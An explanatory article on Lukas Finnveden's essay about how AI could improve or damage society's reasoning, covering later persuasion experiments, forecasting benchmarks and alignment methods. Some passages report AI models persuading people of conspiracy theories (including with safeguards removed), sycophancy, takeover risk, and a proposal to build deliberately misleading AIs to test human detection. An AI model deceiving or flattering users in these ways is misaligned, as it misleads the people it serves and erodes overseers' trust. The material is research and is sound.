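# Lukas Finnveden's "What's important in 'AI for epistemics'?" and the work that followed it

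## What is the post about, and why does it say AI's effect on society's reasoning matters?

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) is an essay by the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden about how artificial intelligence could improve or damage the way a society works out what is true. Finnveden focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate almost all the economically relevant tasks humans do, or that otherwise changes society on that scale. He thinks it could plausibly arrive within ten years and would have a huge effect on what he calls epistemic processes, the ways a society finds, checks and spreads information, such as research, forecasting and journalism. He argues that people should try to steer that effect, and sets out three goals and a list of projects.

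Finnveden uses "AI for epistemics" to cover both technical and social work. The technical work is improving AI's ability to find the truth and help people see it, relative to its other abilities, and measuring how good it is at this. The social work aims to get people to trust AI-produced information as much as it deserves and no more, for example through an independent organisation that checks how truthful popular AIs are. Finnveden writes mostly about the technical work because of how the essay came about, he says, and he does not think the social work matters less. Forethought, the research nonprofit that hosts the essay, later used the phrase more narrowly in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, to mean AI-powered tools and services that help people figure out what's true.

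Forethought dates the essay to 23 August 2024. A day later it was posted on Finnveden's website and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where people interested in AI risk post their work. Finnveden was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his author page on Forethought's site. By December 2025, when he was a guest on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, he was a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

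Many of the essay's ideas come from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, whom Finnveden credits. The two had already written *AGI and Lock-in* with Jess Riedel in 2022. In 2024 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published a long interview with Shulman, which Finnveden lists as previous work. Its topics overlap heavily with the essay's and include how trustworthy AI advisers could change government, how they could have helped the world avoid COVID-19, how a society might use AI to lock in its values, and how to make AI superhuman at forecasting.

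### The hopes and dangers in the January 2024 forerunner

Finnveden had written about the same topic on 3 January 2024 in *Project ideas: Epistemics*, one of five posts listing things people could do about transformative AI besides the usual technical safety work. It also credits Shulman, and it spends as much space on the dangers as on the hopes.

The first hope is that people could become far more confident that an AI wants to find and report the truth than they can usually be about a human. In some cases this depends on progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People could then hand over a difficult question without wondering whether the investigator is biased. The second hope is that AI would make investigations cheaper and more thorough. Society can already converge on an answer when the evidence is overwhelming, and Finnveden expected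 AI to produce such evidence on much harder topics. The third hope is that developers can test an AI on questions whose answers it has never seen, because they can control what it has been exposed to, which is very hard to do with a person. If it keeps answering correctly, that is some evidence that its motives and investigations are sound as well.

This works best where answers can be checked against an independent fact, or ground truth, which much of philosophy lacks. Finnveden accepted that such areas are harder, but hoped that methods shown to work on checkable questions would also work on the rest.

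Finnveden expected AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion, partly because a system that talks to people all over the world and learns from those conversations would get more practice than any human. People's beliefs might then depend less on the truth and more on what the AI's controllers want. Personal AI assistants could protect their users from this, but someone might also ask an assistant to filter out arguments for a view they find reprehensible. If that view is correct, they may never find out. Communities could also pressure their members to filter information this way.

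The last danger is that AI could remove a pressure on people to hold accurate beliefs. Until now, groups have needed reasonably accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, although the link has been loose, as Finnveden illustrates with the spread of religions. If people can leave every decision to AI, their own beliefs could become much less accurate without their losing any power. Finnveden didn't know how important this pressure had been historically, but he found it hard to rule out that it had been important.

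*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) has since reviewed what is known about AI's risks to collective reasoning. Its 30 contributors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the misinformation researchers David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. The review describes three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking), and feedback loops among humans and AIs that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Persuasion is also on Finnveden's list, and offloading is close to his worry about people who no longer need good beliefs. The feedback loops differ from his filtering assistants because they make everyone's ideas more alike, whereas a filter cuts one person or community off from other people's arguments.

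Yang and colleagues write that this homogenisation is already happening, but they call cognitive decline a risk and say fragmentation may follow. They also describe harms that nobody intends, such as sycophancy (an AI telling users what they want to hear) and damage to mental health, whereas Finnveden was thinking mostly of people who control AI and have an agenda. Their hopes are similar to his. They think AI could improve reasoning to an unprecedented degree, but that this "will not happen by default".

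### Unforced errors

In the August essay, Finnveden says there are "very solid" grounds for thinking that AI's effect on society's reasoning matters. He starts from the premise that AI will eventually automate both halves of epistemic work: producing knowledge and communicating it, which includes good and bad kinds of persuasion.

His next premise is that AIs will do more than replace human analysts one for one. Copying software is free, so a careful investigation that only a government can commission today might become available to almost anyone. If developers learn to train AIs that reliably seek the truth, delegating work to them also becomes safer than delegating it to people, because there is less reason to fear deception. AI also makes a better science of reasoning possible. A researcher can give the same model the same question many times, vary the method and see which one does best.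 This doesn't work with human forecasters, because they can't forget how an election turned out and try again. Finnveden also notes a drawback he described in January, that humans lose some of their incentive to reason well.

The third premise is about stakes, and most of the argument depends on it. Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over or humanity to die out. If either happens, Finnveden thinks it will most likely be through "unforced errors", in which people underestimate a risk they would have acted on had they seen it clearly. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of takeover, his own probability of it would more than halve. He also strongly suspects that the powerful people who don't want extinction could stop the few who do.

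That number is his personal judgement of how much of the danger comes from bad beliefs, and he doesn't estimate how much any particular tool would help. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would lower it to below 5% if everyone's beliefs became accurate, and a forecasting service that a few officials consult would achieve some unknown part of that reduction. Even a small part could matter a lot when the outcome is this bad. Finnveden also expects good AI advice to help with moral questions, by showing what a principle would lead to, predicting which ways of deliberating will go badly wrong, and tracing moral disagreements to the facts people disagree about.

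One objection is that people can see a danger clearly and still run into it because they are racing someone. Finnveden raises this in a footnote. He writes that, apart from underestimated risk, a significant reason to worry about AI takeover is a race in which the participants think the gap between winning and losing is about as large as the gap between losing and an AI takeover.

In a toy example of such a race, with invented numbers, two countries each value a takeover at 0, losing the race at 1 and winning it at 2.

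| | The other country races | The other country slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **This country races** | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| **This country slows down** | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If both countries race, there is a 20% chance of takeover and otherwise even odds of winning, which is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to each. If only one races, it wins unless there is a takeover, and it can be careful enough to cut the chance of takeover to 10%. If both slow down, there is no takeover and the odds of winning stay even. Even though both countries judge the risk correctly, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both would prefer that both slow down.

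How dangerous a race must look before racing stops being worthwhile depends on how much winning is worth. Suppose winning is worth 1 + *k* times as much as losing, and a lone racer always faces half the takeover risk of a two-way race. Racing then stops being worthwhile once the risk in a two-way race exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, as in the table, that threshold is 50%. It drops to 20% only if winning is worth a quarter more than losing.

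In reply to the race objection, Finnveden expects that a state that saw a significant probability of takeover would stop races between its own companies. He finds it less obvious how a race between states would end, but he is "decently optimistic" that it would if everyone involved put the risk at 20% or more. In the toy example, a 20% risk is not enough by itself, so the countries would need an agreement that each can check the other is keeping, and he doesn't explain how they would get one. He similarly argues that countries engaged in brinkmanship that risks extinction could find a better way if it were common knowledge that the current path probably ends in doom. Common knowledge is hard to achieve, since each side must know the risk, know that the other side knows it, and so on. AI advice might help here too, and in January Finnveden had suggested using it to design treaties and monitoring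 systems. The race objection therefore weakens the claim that accurate beliefs would prevent most takeovers, but they could well prevent some.

It is also odd to ask AI for advice on whether AI can be trusted. In a footnote to the January post, Finnveden agrees that worries about misalignment should make people trust AI advice less. He thinks the advice may still be useful for a period, for instance because developers have aligned systems at one level of capability and are worried about the next. It is uncertain whether that period will come in time, since the post leaves open whether AI will learn to analyse these problems before or after it can cause them. Finnveden suspects that frightening technologies may come first, because it is easier to tell whether a technology works than whether a policy analysis is right.

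### Would early work have lasting effects?

One reason to start early is that people will need good advice soon. Another would be path-dependence, which means that the outcome depends on early events. If AI will eventually fix society's reasoning whatever anyone does now, early work can only bring the improvement forward. Finnveden offers five considerations that suggest early work could have a lasting effect, though he calls this part of his case less solid than the part about importance.

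Finnveden begins by saying that society already reasons much worse than its technology would allow. This is partly because evidence and skilled people are in short supply, but also because political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe. He doesn't expect those incentives to go away by themselves. The distortion is good evidence that better tools don't automatically lead to better beliefs, but it could equally suggest that today's projects will fail because of the same incentives.

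Finnveden also argues that feedback loops can reinforce both good and bad reasoning. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, he says, but when everyone reasons badly it isn't clear which methods lead towards it. Honest people then make mistakes about which method to use. Others would prefer to believe something else, and the confusion lets them do so while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. In the January post he had thought such loops most likely in fields like ethics, where few objective standards could show people they had gone wrong.

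In 2026, Forethought examined such dynamics in more detail, and outside researchers published formal models of related loops. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats humans and language models as a single system in which people use AI, the AI's text goes back into the pool of data, and developers train new models on it. Depending on how heavily people rely on AI, this loop can improve both humans and models, stabilize, or degrade.

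*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which AI gives people good personalised recommendations. If the recommendations are accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own efforts in response, general knowledge can eventually vanish. In the model, welfare is highest when the AI is only moderately accurate, but better pooling of what humans find out always helps.

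Both are theoretical models, so they don't show which path the world is on, but they do show that a system of this kind can reach very different outcomes. Finnveden's argument depends on that possibility. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about what to build, since in their model just making AI advice more accurate could do harm. Their result fits the social half of Finnveden's programme, which is about how knowledge spreads and whom people trust, better than the technical half.

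For his third consideration, Finnveden borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Here, people don't know what AI will conclude. Most people think their beliefs are true, so they should expect a good new method to agree with them, and they may be happy to support it. Once it has contradicted them, they have a motive to reject it. Finnveden allows for exceptions, such as someone who already distrusts a similar method because it gave unwelcome answers.

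This is the clearest reason to act early, because the opportunity ends once the AI's answers are known. Early support doesn't guarantee much, though, since a politician who praises an AI method in advance can still denounce it when the results arrive, and may suffer little for going back on their word. The January post also argued that an institution that wants people to trust it years from now has to start building a track record soon, and that whoever fills a niche first may keep an advantage.

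The fourth consideration is early investment. Finnveden can easily imagine AI companies continuously working to make their systems good forecasters and strategic analysts, and sharing those abilities with other institutions, but he can just as easily imagine them using AI almost entirely for technical research and development. He takes this as a hint that both futures are possible and that people's actions could determine which one happens, though he concedes that it "might just be a fact of my own ignorance".

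Being able to imagine two futures doesn't show that both are possible. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin can imagine it landing either way, even if it has two heads. And if both futures are possible, something other than early advocacy could settle which one happens, such as what customers will pay for. Finnveden doesn't think neglect would last forever. He writes in a footnote that once AI is capable enough in general, turning it to epistemic work should be easy, with some caveats about alignment. He fears a delay that leads to mistakes around the time transformative AI first appears. That is a smaller claim than path-dependence in the strict sense, and a more believable one, although a mistake at that moment could be permanent.

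The last consideration is who gets access, and when. This matters even without feedback loops or a failure to invest, because important decisions could turn out differently depending on whether the people making them have the technology yet, even if it advances at the same speed. For example, a government that gets good AI advice a year before the opposition does could use that year to make decisions that are hard to undo. Finnveden thinks it would probably be great to make these abilities widely available quickly, if necessary after separating them from dangerous ones such as instructions for building cheap weapons. If they become very powerful, he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can keep a check on the others.

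## Which changes does the post want in AI systems and in how people use them?

Finnveden draws three goals from his case. The first two are for society to adopt good norms for AIs that produce knowledge and for AIs that communicate it. The third is for AIs to be good at finding and conveying the truth relative to their other abilities, and for people to have justified trust in that ability. The text that Forethought hosts gives a short list of measures for each of the first two goals and covers the third at much greater length.

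### AIs that do research and AIs that answer questions

Finnveden uses "AIs that produce knowledge" to mean AIs that do original research, which Wikipedia wouldn't accept because nobody has published it elsewhere. Most people can't redo such work, so they need some other reason to believe it. Finnveden wants whoever runs the AI to be open about how it reached its results. He also wants as little censorship of those results as possible, whether by law or by informal pressure.

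Finnveden would like a government agency to use AI to inform official decisions, or to check whether other AIs in government are truth-seeking. The agency would have to be non-partisan in practice as well as in name. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US set up in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on a budget office whose director the president appoints. His impression is that it has worked fairly well, though he says he is relying on its Wikipedia page and one survey. In that survey, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. However, budget forecasts can eventually be checked against the actual budget, whereas an agency advising on the risk of an AI takeover would have no comparable track record.

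Finnveden also wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to check claims about AI methods. Groups with different politics could inspect the same central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and find that the AIs tend to agree. That agreement is convincing only if the AIs would have made different mistakes. If every group trains on much the same text, the AIs could all share an error.

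Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a later framework from Google with similar aims in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They argue that a trustworthy AI must demonstrate competence, make claims others can test, and behave with intellectual honesty. They also want technical systems that record where information came from. They worry that human peer review of AI work could become obsolete, which would weaken Finnveden's first proposal because publishing a method only helps if someone can follow it.

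For AIs that talk with people and answer their questions, Finnveden wants developers to publish the rules that determine what their AIs communicate, and independent evaluators to report on how truthful the AIs are. The reports could cover:

- how many of an AI's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false;
- what lie-detection tests show about whether it is being dishonest;
- how much it contradicts itself when the context or the audience changes;
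- whether it becomes more evasive, changes its tone or switches to very different sources when a question touches on politics or its developer's business;
- whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking with it about related matters.

The last of these measures what happens to the person. It could therefore expose an AI that misleads people without ever saying anything false.

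Finnveden also suggests two laws. One would stop companies from paying a developer to make its AI favour them. For example, Walmart could not pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT occasionally promote Walmart. It could still buy access to OpenAI's model and run its own chatbot that tells people why they should shop at Walmart, because customers would know whose chatbot it is. The other law would forbid an AI from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things.

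He is warier of a law against blatant falsehoods. Such a law might be good if the judges were reasonable and the threshold for "blatant" were high, but it could be very bad if politicians used it to push their own agenda. The same worry applies to his independent evaluators, since they would have some of the same power to decide which statements count as clearly false.

### Persuading people of true things

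For the third goal, Finnveden proposes three ways to measure an AI's epistemic capabilities against its other capabilities. The first, asymmetric persuasion, compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything at all.

In an example with invented numbers, model A wins over 30 of every 100 people when it argues for a true claim and 28 when it argues for a false one. For model B, the numbers are 24 and 6. A is more persuasive in both cases, but B does better on Finnveden's measure. If half the claims they argue for are true, 52% of the people A wins over end up with a true belief, compared with 80% for B. Being persuaded by A is therefore almost no evidence that the claim is true. But a propagandist could still use B to mislead people. If only one in ten of the propagandist's claims is true, only 31% of the people B wins over end up with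 a true belief.

In 2024 Finnveden thought current models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He based this on Web of Lies, a test from Google DeepMind's work on dangerous capabilities. He wondered whether the result only reflected training that had made the models honest, so he asked Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah said that, to his knowledge, they'd had no trouble getting the model to lie.

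*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model told to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The table shows how many points, on average, belief moved in the direction the model argued.

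| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

These models had a consistent advantage when arguing for the truth only if they were instructed to be accurate. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it didn't, and it often began arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

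Other results in the study are more favourable to the truth. When the first model argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their views by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. An immediate correction more than undid the false persuasion. Costello and colleagues also asked some participants to write a social media post before and after the conversation. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting one raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model people talked to.

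So Finnveden's remark about the models of 2024 doesn't hold as a general rule. Whether an AI favours the truth depends a lot on how its developer trained it and what its operator tells it to do. This makes asymmetric persuasion a more useful goal than it would be if models favoured the truth anyway. The accuracy instruction is an easy way to get some of this asymmetry, but only operators who want the asymmetry will use it, and anyone with a model whose safeguards have been removed can leave it out.

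Another large experiment helps explain why false claims are so persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Telling a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any of the other seven strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

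Those extra facts were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

However, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims without making it significantly more persuasive. More likely, models pushed to produce more facts run short of good ones. Most political positions aren't simply true or false, so the experiment measures the accuracy of the arguments and can't directly show whether truth has an advantage. But it does suggest that a developer who trains a model only to persuade will unintentionally make it less accurate.

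AI has also become better than skilled humans at persuasion, at least in writing, as Finnveden had expected in January 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and researched them for about eight hours. AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more. Finnveden had thought practice would give AI part of its edge, but the study suggests the edge comes from writing more text faster. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had coaching. That advantage works for false claims too, so it matters whether the AI favours true ones.

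### Understanding and building

Finnveden's second measure compares how useful AI is for understanding and predicting the world with how useful it is for building new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, robotics, and research on AI and biology. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it's good for AI to be more useful for understanding than for building. He fears that new technologies will cause accidents, above all an AI takeover, or that people will misuse them, for example to make bioweapons. He thinks better understanding could reduce both risks.

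This is only a useful distinction if it's possible to speed up one side without speeding up the other equally. Finnveden gives four differences that make him think so:

- People building technology usually get better feedback from reality.
- Accurate mathematical models are usually easier to make for technology, and more helpful.
- Technology is more specialised and divides more easily into parts, while understanding the world means combining a lot of messy information from many fields.
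- Technology is usually less political, so there is less bias to correct.

Finnveden says there are exceptions to all four. He considers feedback and mathematics the most important because they determine how people can work. With good feedback, a researcher can try many plausible ideas until one succeeds, or train a neural network that nobody understands and see whether it solves the problem. With precise mathematics, it's usually not too hard to check a theory once someone has it. A diplomat can't repeat a treaty to compare the results, as a programmer can rerun a program, and so has to rely on imprecise reasoning and on intuition learned from a few cases or from other fields. Finnveden adds that this reasoning must also meet a higher standard, because it has to be good enough to trust, not just to suggest ideas.

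Forecasting belongs to understanding, but AI developers can train on forecasts about next month much as they train on code, because feedback comes quickly. Forecasts about the next thirty years are more like philosophy, which offers little feedback to train on. To predict which abilities will lag, it may therefore be better to look at the available feedback than at the subject.

### Knowledge that developers can't use

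The third measure, aligned capabilities, compares the knowledge that developers can use for their goals with the knowledge that AIs can use for their own. If AIs can use more, an AI takeover becomes more likely, because the AIs may have powers that humans lack and may take people by surprise.

The gap can do damage even without a takeover. Training requires a way to score the AI's performance, and some goals are much easier to score than others. It's easier to check whether an AI persuaded someone than whether it persuaded them of something true. It's also easier to check whether a new technology works than whether an AI correctly forecast if releasing it would cause a catastrophe. Developers could then use an AI's full abilities for persuasion and invention, but not for honesty and foresight. Finnveden uses this argument to connect the third measure to the other two.

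Finnveden gives the example of an AI that developers train to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only its predicted prices. If it inferred that a war was likely, for example, this might show up only as a lower predicted share price, and diplomats couldn't use the inference.

Finnveden hopes three related lines of alignment research can extract such knowledge. Scalable oversight makes human supervisors more capable than the AI they supervise, usually by letting them use that AI. They might have it break an argument into small steps, then check some of the steps themselves. Weak-to-strong generalization, an approach from OpenAI, studies whether a stronger model trained by a weaker supervisor learns to do the task better than its supervisor can. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by the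 Alignment Research Center, is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer and reward it for honesty.

All three would improve aligned capabilities directly. Finnveden thinks they would also help more with understanding than with building, because they matter most where feedback is poor. They would also make persuasion more asymmetric, because people could be more sceptical of an AI's unsupported claims while still believing it when they have checked parts of its argument or have good scientific reasons to think its training made it honest.

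Someone who checks only some of the steps in an argument can miss the false ones. If two of an argument's 40 steps are false, checking 10 at random gives a 44% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 gives a 76% chance. An argument can also mislead when every step is true. Costello and colleagues found that arguments for conspiracy theories still persuaded people in the most accurate quarter of conversations, where the AI could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context. To catch this, a supervisor has to check whether the conclusion follows and what the AI has left out, which is much harder than checking facts one by one.

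### Testing which arguments lead people to the truth

Finnveden therefore also proposes experiments to find out which arguments and ways of talking with an AI tend to lead people towards the truth and which tend to mislead them. For example, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested training AIs to manipulate people, seeing which techniques they use, and learning to detect those techniques. The aim is to study human judgement with an AI's help, because an AI that is right is of limited use if people believe it for bad reasons or don't believe it at all.

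Finnveden thought these experiments were more urgent than similar work on AIs alone. Researchers can postpone some tests of AIs and later use past events the AI hasn't seen (past-casting), but this doesn't work with people. To test whether AI advice improves people's one-year forecasts, researchers have to ask the questions and wait a year. If transformative AI is five years away, they can run at most five such studies in a row, and fewer if they need the results of each study to design the next.

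Finnveden also expected that results from technical questions might not carry over to political ones. An argument that helps someone decide whether code has a hidden backdoor may not help them predict what would happen if the US made a particular deal with China about transformative AI. He thought political questions of this kind were especially important. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 used political and emotive topics and compared ways of arguing, but the AI was trying to move people to a position the researchers had chosen. Finnveden also wants to know how an AI should advise people trying to work out an answer nobody knows yet.

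### The trouble with slow feedback

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about philosophy and AI, has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, because training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback, and these fields have neither. In comments on LessWrong in 2026, he said this was already happening. AI could think faster and more cheaply than people and knew more than any of them, but he found it surprisingly unhelpful outside areas like mathematics and coding. For instance, he couldn't give it a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its judgement of whether the conclusions were reasonable.

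Dai also thinks AI could make hard-to-check fields worse in absolute terms, if it becomes better at inventing plausible ideas and convincing people of them than at making real progress. The persuasion experiments make this more believable, since they show AI convincing people of false claims by presenting many apparent facts. He sees a particular problem for AI-assisted philosophy, because arguments, counterarguments and replies branch so quickly that nobody can follow them all, and philosophers who have read the same ones still disagree. An AI may have poor judgement about which branches to pursue, or produce more than people can read in time.

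One reply on LessWrong was that language models are worse than humans at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice mistakes. They have been improving, and people are trying several ways to close the gap. In another thread, where he had made a similar point, the person who replied conceded more, saying that AI's reasoning in these fields would improve faster than its general abilities only if developers changed how AIs learn, paid for much more data and feedback on good reasoning about fuzzy questions, or built software around the models that gets better reasoning out of them.

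Those replies give reasons for hope, but better metacognition would also help AI with coding and AI research, so it might not change the balance. Dai has a more hopeful thought, though he isn't sure what follows from it. AI might speed up strategy and philosophy more than science and technology, which may have to wait for experiments. That would require AIs that can tell good arguments from bad ones without feedback, and he thinks they lack this ability.

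The objection mostly strengthens Finnveden's case. He had already named feedback as one of the two main differences between understanding and building, and if AI companies were going to fix the imbalance anyway, there would be little reason for anyone else to work on it. The objection does count against his expectation that AI will be easy to use for epistemic work once it is capable enough in general. It also raises the question of whether his remedies are enough. Scalable oversight and the related methods can bring out good judgement that an AI already has, like the hypotheses behind the stock prices. But if today's AIs have little good judgement about philosophy or strategy, developers will first have to find a way to teach it.

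## How does the post choose projects, and how have its forecasting proposals turned out?

Finnveden thinks it is easy to make AI better at forecasting or policy analysis in the short run, but he worries that most such improvements won't matter a couple of years later because AI is advancing so fast. In the post, which Forethought hosts, he looks for projects with lasting benefits and gives two main reasons why many won't have them.

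Finnveden chooses projects partly on the basis of the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. For example, a team might spend a year writing down how experts forecast elections, and the next model might then forecast better without those instructions. He therefore prefers projects that become more useful as computing gets cheaper, such as ways of generating large amounts of training data.

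The other is that somebody with more money may do the same work better. AI companies already have huge incentives to build agents that can work for longer and use ordinary software, and to learn how to train models on data generated by other models. This work will also improve forecasting, so Finnveden would leave it to them. A project that breaks both rules can still have some value, because the people who worked on it may have learned skills they can use on later models.

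### Showing people what is coming

A project can also help indirectly, by showing AI companies and governments what AI will soon be able to do. Finnveden most wants these groups to make well-informed decisions, and they will have the best access to advanced models. A good demonstration might persuade them to invest in AI for epistemics. It might also reveal the advantage AI companies are about to gain, prompting others to demand more openness and find their own ways to check AI's methods.

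This indirect approach is much easier than improving future AI directly. The results are easy to measure, and it doesn't matter much if the method fails on later models or a richer competitor overtakes the organisation behind it. But Finnveden isn't sure that demonstrations of forecasting would change anyone's mind. People may instead judge AI by how smart a model seems, how it does on other tests, or how fast AI is changing the world around them. He is only "somewhat" in favour of this approach, and recommends keeping to its most promising forms, such as making sure there is always a great forecasting benchmark.

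Finnveden doubts that people will reject forecasts with explicit probabilities from AI just because the practice hasn't caught on widely among humans. He guesses that the methods are useful, but not enough for an outsider who has them to outcompete an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change their habits slowly. AI developers, by contrast, are already used to scoring their systems with numbers. He also expects AI to have so many other advantages over human experts that there will eventually be strong incentives to switch to it.

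Price is another reason to expect AI forecasting to spread. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes and cost $8. Superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been far more accurate than most, would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars. Alexander is still pessimistic about the effect on public debate, because people already post false claims that any chatbot could correct. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasts can also be hard to use in practice, because decision-makers can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would change it.

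### Forecasting tomorrow, next year and the next decade

Finnveden describes the forecasting system he would like to exist when transformative AI arrives. He expects it to still use base rates (how often similar things have happened before), but flexibly, as a human forecaster does, instead of following a fixed series of steps like the systems of 2024. How it learns would depend on how far ahead it forecasts.

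Questions about tomorrow's news provide plenty of feedback for training AI forecasters. One AI writes questions about the next day's newspaper, others answer them, and another reads the paper and records what happened. Developers train the forecasters on the results. These models will learn many rules of thumb that are hard to put into words.

Feedback is much scarcer for questions that resolve in 1 to 12 months. In two years, a forecaster working a day ahead can complete about 730 rounds of prediction and correction, but one working six months ahead gets four. Finnveden would use these longer-range questions to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Researchers would tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they do, and compare their forecasts. They could then teach models the best strategies, for example by training them on passages of reasoning that led to good forecasts.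 The longer-range forecasters could also consult the short-range ones, whose reliability researchers would know well.

For forecasts more than a year ahead, too few outcomes are known in time to train the AI on them, so people have to judge its reasoning instead. They learn which kinds of reasoning to reward from the medium-range experiments. This works best if people can understand the lessons, such as that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. A 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for unknown reasons would be less useful, because nobody could tell whether it should also work for ten-year forecasts.

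Finnveden also proposes that a team make AIs as subtly misleading as possible on medium-range questions, to see whether the people using them notice. If those people's forecasts are terrible, they should assume that an AI with hidden goals could mislead them on long-range questions too.

The riskiest step is from forecasting months ahead to forecasting decades ahead. Metaculus, a forecasting website, reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. If a situation has a 2% chance of ending each month, it has an 89% chance of lasting six months but only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. An AI that had learned from six-month questions to bet against change would do badly on ten-year questions unless it also understood why the rule had worked.

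### Finding enough questions

Several of Finnveden's projects would supply the questions and tests that such a system needs. He wants AIs to write forecasting questions and look up the answers automatically. This fits his first rule well because more computing power produces more questions. His main concern in 2024 was that models might not yet be good enough to make this easy.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, has automated part of the work of writing questions. It issues 500 questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, October 2025). Software produces half of them by filling in templates with data from sources such as Wikipedia and stock prices. One question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half come from prediction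 markets and forecasting websites. Templates can produce unlimited questions, but only about things that somebody already records, which leaves out most of what a diplomat would want to ask.

Past-casting asks an AI to forecast past events it hasn't seen, which supplies more questions without having to wait for the answers. Keeping the outcomes hidden is difficult. For example, a news article published before an event may have been updated later with the result. Finnveden notes that Halawi and colleagues avoided this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, but their system then couldn't read most of the web. He suggests checking a page's date against old copies of the internet. The check needn't be perfect, since mistaking an old page for a new one only leaves the AI with slightly less to read.

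The Financial Times has tried past-casting on interest rates, according to *Not So Fast* (2026), a post by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The newspaper tested an AI on the US Federal Reserve's decisions from November 2024 onwards, and took steps to keep later information out. The AI did only as well as the market, and it said it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices for one of its forecasts. So even when no later information leaks in, it can be hard to tell whether an AI has worked out an answer or copied one. The test was also small, because the Federal Reserve sets rates only about eight times a year.

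For longer-range forecasting experiments, Finnveden suggests training models on text in date order. A developer who saved copies along the way would get a series of models, each with no information from after a certain date. He doesn't know whether this would make the models worse. It might make them better, because a model that keeps being trained on events it hasn't seen can't rely as much on memory. Developers who want to use the same text more than once would have to finish all the repeats for one period before moving to the next, though they might prefer to spread them out. Companies have to choose the order before an expensive training run starts, so someone needs to do small trials first.

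A model that knows nothing of the last hundred years would be even harder to build. Finnveden expects that AIs would have to write most of its training text, and those AIs would know about the present and might include some of that knowledge in the text.

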